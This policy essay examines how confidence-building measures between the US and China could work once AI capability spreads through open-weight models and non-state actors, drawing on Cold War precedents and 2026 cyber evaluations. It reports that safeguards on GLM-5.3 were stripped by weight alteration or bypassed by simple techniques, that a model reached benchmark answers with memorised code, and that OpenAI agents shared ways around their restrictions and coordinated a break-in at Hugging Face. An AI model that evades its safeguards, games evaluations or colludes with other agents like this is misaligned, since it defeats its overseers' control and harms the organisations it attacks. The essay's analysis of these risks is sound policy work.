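# Reassurance between states when AI capability spreads through open-weight models and non-state actors

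## What do confidence-building measures assume about the states that use them?

In international relations, reassurance means convincing another state that one does not intend, and is not preparing, to harm it. Governments have always done some of this through envoys and treaties. The organised form dates from the Cold War, when the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 left American and Soviet leaders afraid of a war that neither side had chosen. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. Over the next 25 years they and their allies added rules for warships that met at sea, advance notice of large military exercises, and eventually inspections. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, meaning agreed practices that reduce fear and misreading between states without limiting arms.

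Researchers and some officers now want similar measures for artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China. But governments don't control AI the way navies control warships. Private firms build the most capable systems, anyone can download some of the others, and criminals already use them. Neither government controls everyone who could do harm, and what reassurance between them can still achieve depends a good deal on how the older measures worked and what their designers could take for granted.

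### What a promise has to cost

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 Center for a New American Security report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, sorts confidence-building measures into four families, following an older scheme by Marie-France Desjardins. States can share information and keep lines of contact open, let in inspectors and observers, agree on "rules of the road" for forces that meet, or accept limits on the readiness and operations of their troops. Under arms control, by contrast, a state agrees to forgo developing, building, fielding or using some weapon. The border is a little blurred, since a cap on the size of an exercise is also a limit, but such a cap restricts an army's activities without restricting what it owns.

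A government that plans an attack has every reason to deny it, so a sensible opponent will give a denial little weight. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives what has become the standard explanation of how states can still reassure each other. It relies on costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state will risk and an untrustworthy one mostly will not. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture that both kinds of state would make equally readily is no evidence of trustworthiness.

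How much a gesture reassures a government depends on how likely a hostile state would be to make it, as a calculation much simpler than Kydd's own model shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is peaceful. A peaceful rival would certainly make some gesture, and a hostile one would make it with probability *q*. After the government sees the gesture, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the rival is peaceful at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). If a hostile state loses nothing by making the gesture, it will always make it, so *q* is 1 and the chance stays at 30%. If it would lose enough to bring *q* down to 0.2, the chance rises to about 68%.

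A reassuring signal can be too risky even for a peaceful state to send. Scholars disagree about how often states can find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but safe enough to send. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that they often can. Others think that a rational, benign state can always find one. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. The participants did not face the risks of war, so the results are better evidence about whether the model's reasoning is consistent than about how a defence ministry would behave.

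Most confidence-building measures are promises that are easy to make but require sacrifices to keep. They differ from promises that require a sacrifice up front, as when a state withdraws troops before it gets anything in return. Their value therefore depends on whether anyone can tell when a state has stopped keeping them.

### Warships, 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes close passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber making another pass at the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral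 Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement sets practical rules. Ships must keep well clear of one another and not hinder the other side's formations, and a ship on surveillance must keep a safe distance. Neither side may simulate attacks, throw objects towards passing ships, shine lights on their bridges or perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) online summary, each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The agreement does not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet.

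Pedrozo repeats an estimate that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, but relations between the two governments were warming in the same period, so the drop can't all be credited to the agreement. Better evidence that the agreement worked comes from October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, even though the superpowers were backing opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War. Later lapses included a deliberate bumping in the Black Sea in 1988.

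By Kydd's test, the signing of the 1972 agreement proved very little about Soviet intentions, because a hostile Soviet Union could also have signed to avoid a war started by a helmsman's mistake. The agreement worked mainly as a set of traffic rules. Both sides had to want to avoid accidents and be able to see whether the other's captains were following the rules, but neither had to trust the other's larger intentions.

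### Armies, 1975 and 1986

On land, states feared a surprise attack, because an army massing for an exercise looks much like one massing for an invasion. In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, nearly all of Europe together with the United States and Canada, signed the Helsinki Final Act at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, describes the Act as politically binding but not a treaty. CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) committed the signatories to give at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe, chiefly the Soviet Union, had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European signatory. Notice of smaller exercises was voluntary, as were invitations to observers.

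NATO members quickly began giving notice of military exercises. A British minister told Parliament that they had given notice of seven by January 1976 (Hansard, 1976). These included every exercise above the threshold and, it seems, some below it.

Eleven years later, CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) tightened these measures. It doubled the notice period to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. The host had to invite observers to activities involving 17,000 troops or more. States exchanged a calendar of the coming year's exercises, and a transitional rule for 1987 allowed activities of more than 75,000 troops only if they were listed in the calendar exchanged by 15 December 1986. Most important, a state that doubted a neighbour's account could demand an inspection on the ground. The neighbour could not refuse, though no state had to accept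 more than three inspections a year.

These rules burdened an aggressor more than a peaceful state, as Kydd's theory requires. A peaceful army lost some privacy and some freedom to change its plans. An army preparing to attack under cover of an exercise could easily sign, but keeping the promise would have ruined the attack, because it had to announce the exercise six weeks ahead and let foreign officers watch. If it gave no notice, its silence would have raised the alarm.

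### Five things taken for granted

These arrangements depended on five conditions so ordinary in 1972 or 1986 that hardly anyone needed to mention them. AI disrupts all five, some more than others.

Confidence-building measures assume that governments hold the capability in question. That was true of missile cruisers and tank divisions, but frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come mostly from companies. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and a laboratory at Berkeley, notes that most developers are outside government. It adds that officials may struggle to give assurances abroad if they do not know what capabilities exist at home.

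Companies are only one kind of non-state actor, a term for any person or group acting without a government's authority, and the kinds differ in what they want and how easily governments can control them. A large developer has a known address, lawyers and a lot to lose, so its government can summon and regulate it. Smaller firms, many of which adapt models that others trained, are harder to track. Criminals mostly want money and would rather not start a war, while terrorists may want to start one. Individuals acting alone can have almost any motive and are usually unknown before they act.

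Confidence-building measures assume that the parties are few. Thirty-five signatories is not a tiny number, but the list was closed and included the states whose armies people worried about. A closed model, which users reach only through a service its developer controls, allows something similar because the developer can refuse a request or cut off an account. An open-weight model has no fixed list of users, since anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Shoker and colleagues recall GPT-4chan, a freely available model that someone retrained on posts from the forum 4chan and uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face restricted access and eventually removed it, but removing a model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. How much governments should worry about this diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to many others,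 depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

Confidence-building measures assume that states can see each other's conduct. Thirteen thousand soldiers on the move are hard to hide, and a ship's crew can see another ship cut across its bow. But an outsider cannot read a machine's code by looking at it, as CNAS pointed out for military drones, and an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A foreign government can observe almost nothing when someone runs a downloaded model on a few rented computers. Shoker and colleagues attribute the emphasis on controlling chips to the ease with which software spreads and evades monitoring, but they doubt that hardware controls will be enough to prevent misuse.

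Confidence-building measures assume that states can identify who caused an incident. When two destroyers collide, both sides know whose ships were involved, even if they dispute who was at fault. An attack carried out with an AI model may come from a government, a gang or one person. Working out who did it can take longer than a crisis allows, and blaming the wrong party could turn a crime into a confrontation between states. Watermarks on a model's output offer only limited help. Shoker and colleagues report that people can remove them and can even add them to authentic material.

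Confidence-building measures assume that a state can keep the promises it makes, as Gorshkov could by giving his captains orders. This assumption had begun to fail at sea well before anyone applied it to AI. Pedrozo objects to an Incidents at Sea agreement with China partly because it would bind only the two navies, while most of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese law-enforcement vessels and civilian boats. In March 2009, two commercial cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. The cargo ships were proxies, meaning non-state actors that a government directs, supports or knowingly tolerates. Washington and Moscow signed a protocol in 1973 that protected nonmilitary ships from mock attacks by the two navies, but it placed no duties on the nonmilitary ships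 themselves.

Pedrozo is a retired naval officer arguing a case, and some of his other reasons, such as not wanting to flatter the Chinese navy by treating it as an equal, are matters of taste. But this objection seems to me hard to answer, and the problem is worse for AI. Beijing could have told the cargo ships to go home, but neither government can give orders to a stranger abroad who has downloaded a model, or take the download back. The most either can honestly promise is due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its own territory. That is a much weaker promise than Gorshkov's.

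### The first proposals for AI

Most of the five conditions still hold for a government's own military systems, and the first proposals dealt with those systems. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested the Cold War measures as one model for managing the risks of military AI. In a January 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre listed many possible measures, including Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival states), openness about how militaries test their systems, and a commitment that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

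The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would adapt the 1972 rules to drones and robotic ships. It would avoid the problem of unreadable code by governing only how a machine behaves in the open, where other militaries can watch it. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as his example. But the two countries had already signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, and the incidents continued.

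Horowitz and Scharre deal only with states and their militaries, although one of their historical models, the old law of maritime prize, also covered private parties. It set rules for warships and for privateers, private ships that fought under a government's licence. They use it as an analogy for machines that operate out of reach of their commanders, and do not consider what it might suggest about private firms. The spread of weapons did come up in the early discussion, but it did not shape the measures proposed. At the event recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), a speaker named proliferation as one of two large categories of risk, with autonomous drones as the obvious example.

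By 2023, work on confidence-building measures had moved from drones to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Shoker and colleagues held a workshop with people from AI laboratories, government, universities and civil society. Some of the measures it produced were familiar from Cold War diplomacy, such as hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint crisis exercises. Others were company practices, such as publishing a "system card" that describes what a model can do and where it fails, or marking the model's output as machine-made. Either laboratories or governments could carry out the measures. Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders have trouble checking a system card and that a hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, the People's Liberation Army declined a call from the American defence secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed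 the United States.

The scheme therefore included large developers as partners but gave much less attention to hostile non-state actors. The workshop excluded cyber risks on the ground that they deserved their own forum, which left out one of the main fields in which criminals would come to use AI. Hostile groups do appear in a passage on chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, which raises the concern that language models could give "non-state threat actors" new routes to such weapons. The proposed remedy is for laboratories to share the datasets they use to train and test a model's refusals of dangerous requests. This is sensible for models that developers control, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who can retrain a model can also make it less safe, as a footnote in the same proceedings acknowledges.

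## How far has dangerous AI capability spread beyond governments and leading firms?

Most researchers who measured the gap in 2026 found that open-weight models were between four and seven months behind the leading models. A government could start judging what someone with a downloaded model can do today by looking at what the leading laboratories offered about half a year ago. Those laboratories are mostly American firms that keep their weights private. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms, including Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

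The lag before open-weight models catch up matters for reassurance because it is roughly how long two governments can reach everyone who has a new capability by regulating a few companies. After that, the governments can still make promises about those companies, but others will have the capability too.

### Months behind

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compares models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. For each day in that period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any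 kind was not significantly better. Their rule is generous to open-weight models. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Open-weight models may lag by more than six months. Edwards and Emberson note that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. The lag also varies with the skill. Epoch AI's page of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

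The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag specifically in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran the model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 company machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in most of 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. The lag in general ability has not shrunk, since Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

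Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the American standards institute, NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

Even if open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can be wide. The difference in score is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the points closed models gain each month, so it grows when closed models speed up, even if the lag stays the same. Closed models did speed up in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The institute warned that its figure of four to seven months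 for the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### Why the hacking tests disagree

Two reports from 2026 could give opposite impressions of how far advanced cyber capabilities have spread. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot AI's newest model trailed far behind the top American ones. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic, that open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

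Both accounts draw on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It consists of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model receives a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into a working attack. It can pass several milestones on the way to the most serious one, the ability to run any code on the target.

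Shen's figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the exact counts from Anthropic's test. Z.ai also published its own score, which the technology news site KrASIA reported.

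| Who ran the test | What the figure counts | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Overall score | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 76% on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Flaws on which the model reached the final milestone | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
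| Z.ai | Overall score | GLM-5.3: 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of closed model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so a near-tie between them means that by August an open-weight model had reached the level of a closed model from April. That agrees well with NIST's estimate. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models of July, and Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. In both comparisons, the open-weight model came out well behind. These results don't contradict each other, because an open-weight model can match the best models of last spring and still be far behind the best ones today.

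The scoring also differs. The overall score gives credit for earlier milestones, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without reaching the last milestone on any flaw. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so both of its percentages are low, and a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could be due to chance.

Open-weight models had also changed. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the government study, and about two months later its successor scored 54% by Z.ai's own measurement. That second score deserves some caution because Z.ai was testing its own product. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that follows the long and expensive first stage, and says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. If that is right, a firm can greatly improve a model's hacking within a couple of months without building a new base model. The July study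 was accurate about Kimi K3, but within weeks it was out of date about open-weight models in general.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains when customers worry about open ones, while Z.ai gains from looking close to the leaders. Despite these different interests, both companies' figures show a model close to what Anthropic had in April and clearly weaker than what it had later.

### Finding a flaw and finishing an attack

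Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on short, well-defined problems. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5% for the open-weight GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for the closed Mythos 5, according to KrASIA. These similar scores may be weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed how GLM-5.3 found them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of those runs it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this inflates scores for both kinds of model, but nobody knows whether it inflates them equally.

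The gap between open-weight and closed models appears wider on longer attacks. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions a score of 12 out of 12 for another closed model. The tests were not identical, so the scores can't be used to calculate how many times better the closed models are, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios alone. Help Net Security reports that closed models began a similar progression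 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag for long attacks may therefore be closer to eight months than four.

Kimi K3 shows the same weakness on "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 of 32 on average while the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 could attack a bank or a ministry.

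### Who has used these models

Tests show what a model can do when a researcher asks it to attack something. There is less evidence about what real attackers do, and most of it comes from security companies, which see only part of this activity and sell protection against it.

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, who reported the finding for Bloomberg, do not say whether the hackers were criminals or worked for a government. They report that several Chinese developers have since reduced the offensive abilities of new models, after Beijing proposed export controls on the most dangerous AI tools.

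TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August 2026 that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI to do routine work and develop malicious software. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, although DeepSeek's are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise. The figures don't show whether AI caused the increase, because a group that receives more money or more orders from its government may both start using AI and attack more often.

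Criminals use AI too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited. It also cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

These reports make it likely that government hackers and criminals use the same downloadable models, though they don't show how often. The overlap matters because an investigator who finds traces of DeepSeek in an attack learns almost nothing about who ordered it. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese model, its use isn't evidence that the attacker is Chinese, because people anywhere can download it.

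### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and less alarming. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards as a precaution to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would help.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI assistance helps novices with laboratory work, and found no significant effect on the primary outcome. This is better evidence than a benchmark of exam-style questions because the trial randomly assigned participants and compared what they managed to do with and without AI. But the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

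The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025. If the general lag of four to six months applies to biology, people could download models of that standard by around the beginning of 2026 and have had better ones since. Nobody has established that it does, and AISI says that its cyber results support no inference about other abilities. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt the more frightening claims about 2025's models, but governments can learn little from it about the models their citizens can download now. Users also face weaker safeguards with GLM-5.2, which CAISI found blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

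### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, close accounts, watch for suspicious use, repair a failed safeguard and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights. As with GPT-4chan, removing the original does not affect the copies, which users can run unmonitored on private machines. The developer may publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

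The remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in parameters that users can change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the official version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. When Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to remove the refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6%, and Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Tom's Hardware also reports that two simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% and 92% of Anthropic's tests without any change to the weights. Fasano and colleagues say the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic's tests of its own models are not independent evidence. Safeguards also hardly hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek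 V4-Pro.

Safeguards on open-weight models are weak mainly because the weights are public, though more effort by developers would help a little. CAISI notes that users who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well they resist cleverly worded requests.

The same freedom also has benefits. A hospital or a security team can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

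A released model can also become less dangerous over time, because defenders with access to a better closed model can look for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview at first to selected defenders, who according to Fasano and colleagues found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This head start is the best argument for caring about a lag of only a few months. Its value depends on whether people install the repairs, and a company that updates its systems once a year gains little from a four-month lead.

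### What is still scarce

Very few organizations can train a leading model. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 66 trillion trillion calculations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 trillion trillion. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. On these estimates, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing.

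Some of that saving may come from copying. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by training it on the answers of stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a method called "distillation". Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven.

Matching the strongest AI models costs less than developing them first, but it still takes a well-funded company. A criminal gang or terrorist cell can't train such a model and has to wait for someone to release or leak one. Because so few firms can make the strongest models, governments have some control over these models that they lose once the models are released.

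Skill is becoming less scarce, though how quickly is hard to say. In one of the tests that Kumari describes, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. However, the people who spent those 20 minutes were working with a security research team, and a novice might not have known what to ask for or whether the result worked. AISI's simulated attacks start with access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in, avoid notice and make use of whatever he finds. The groups that TeamT5 follows were experienced before they had AI. So far, the public record better supports the view that these models help capable hackers do more than the view that they turn beginners into experts,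 though the second effect would be harder to see at first.

Hardware is a more definite limit. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 terabytes. A common type of AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone therefore need at least 19 accelerators, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. Few individuals own anywhere near that many accelerators.

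Smaller models need less hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts that model at 750 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has the same base. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 375 gigabytes and would fit on five accelerators, which an extortion gang could buy. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that built the $20 exploit, is smaller still.

Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models will therefore rent, either by paying a company that already runs the model or by hiring machines and loading their own copy. Renting is cheap, with AISI estimating that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. But a hosting company has customers, payment records and a location, so its government can impose duties on it much as it can on a developer.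 A company that runs the model can also refuse requests or close an account. A company that only rents out machines sees less of what its customers do, and a customer it turns away can take the same file to a host in another country.

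## How much of the danger can a promise between two governments reach?

If criminals can download a capable model, a promise between Washington and Beijing about their national AI programmes may seem to add little safety. The argument is that much of the danger from AI comes from actors whom neither government directs, that the promise does not bind those actors, and that developers in other countries can still supply a dangerous capability if the two states hold it back.

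People who favour cooperation accept much of this. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and four of its members discuss criminals and terrorists in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. One of them, Qi Haotian, writes that commitments between states can't be enough on their own, because models, cloud services and skilled people all cross borders. He still thinks cooperation between the United States and China is necessary and achievable. Whether the sceptical conclusion follows depends on how much of the danger a promise between the two governments can still reach.

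### Four channels, with invented numbers

AI could harm the two countries in four ways. One government could use it against the other. A company could lose control of a system it was building or testing. Criminals, terrorists or lone individuals could misuse a model. And a government could misread an incident and wrongly blame its rival.

Accidents by AI developers became a practical concern in 2026. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, describes two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In the first, agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted about 18,000 times and shared ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either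 incident, so no promise by China about Chinese programmes could have prevented them.

Nobody has measured how much of the total danger comes through each channel. Bengio and colleagues divide AI's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. They put a cyberattack by a government under the same heading as one by a gang, so their scheme can't be used to work out each channel's share.

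The shares in this example are therefore invented. Suppose the total risk is 100 points, with 30 from state conduct, 15 from developers' accidents, 40 from misuse by non-state actors and 15 from misread incidents.

| What the two governments achieve | Points removed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| They halve the risk from state conduct | 15 of 30 | 15 |
| They also halve misread incidents | 7.5 of 15 | 22.5 |
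| They also halve developers' accidents | 7.5 of 15 | 30 |
| They also cut non-state misuse by a quarter | 10 of 40 | 40 |

A promise that covers only state conduct could remove at most 30 points, even if both governments kept it perfectly. Once they have a reasonably firm promise about their own programmes, they may gain more by widening its scope than by making it firmer. Misuse is probably the hardest channel to affect, but it is also the largest in this example, so cutting it by a quarter removes more points than halving accidents does.

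The answer depends on how much of the danger comes from state conduct. If state conduct made up 60 points, halving it would remove 30, and the sceptic's objection would be much weaker. If it made up 10, halving it would remove only 5.

The premise that much of the danger comes from non-state actors is a claim about these shares, and counting attackers is a poor way to test it. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year that cost their victims $10 million each, or $10 billion in all. A war that would cost $10 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting in any year has the same expected annual cost. Criminals would be behind almost every incident, yet half of the danger would come from states. So much of the danger could well come from non-state actors while a large share still comes from states.

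### Reaching criminals through their suppliers

A promise about national programmes binds only the governments that make it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a gang of fraudsters cannot break that promise.

But each government could make promises about the developers on its territory as well as its own programmes. A gang can't train a leading model itself, so a rule that stops a developer from releasing one also keeps the gang from getting it, at least until somebody else builds an equivalent. Governments can therefore affect misuse without having to find, persuade or deter the criminals themselves.

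In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules for AI developers apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The company may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. A newer Chinese framework covers more unusual dangers, such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance.

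By Zhao's account, the binding rules cover a developer that runs a chatbot in China, as DeepSeek does, but they might not cover one that only posted weights for foreigners to download. Beijing could presumably close this gap, and it may have informal ways to influence a company.

The American government has relied more on consent. According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary evaluations of high-risk frontier models before their release. The article also notes that both governments value open-weight models. The American AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China has long treated them as central to its industrial strategy. It is therefore easier to show that the two states could restrain their developers than that they would choose to.

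### One release is enough

For much of the Cold War, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each chose to keep it secret. The secret came out anyway when the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a more general problem. Suppose several actors can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each decides separately whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do harm, most of them may see this, but it takes only one who overestimates the benefits enough to go ahead. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make such an error. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and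 their estimates are unbiased on average.

If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the action is clearly harmful and each actor alone would probably refrain, but with four actors the chance that at least one acts is already about 50%.

The same formula applies to a bilateral promise about developers. Suppose that ten developers can each build some dangerous model and that each would release its weights with probability 10%. The chance of at least one release is 65%. If the two governments bind only two of the ten, it falls to 57%, a small gain for the diplomatic effort. If they bind five, it is 41%, and if they bind nine, it is 10%. Most of the reduction comes only when few developers remain unbound.

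The rules must also work. If each of the nine bound developers still had a 2% chance of releasing the model, because of a leak or a lenient regulator, the chance of at least one release would be about 25% instead of 10%. And if the one unbound developer were a reckless firm with a 50% chance of releasing it, the overall chance would be 50% even with perfect control over the other nine.

The model fits real developers imperfectly. Firms that rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, and adding another firm raises the risk by less than the formula implies. But the actors in the model care only about the common good, whereas a company may win customers and prestige by releasing its weights. That probably makes each firm more likely to release than if it acted only on its judgement of the danger.

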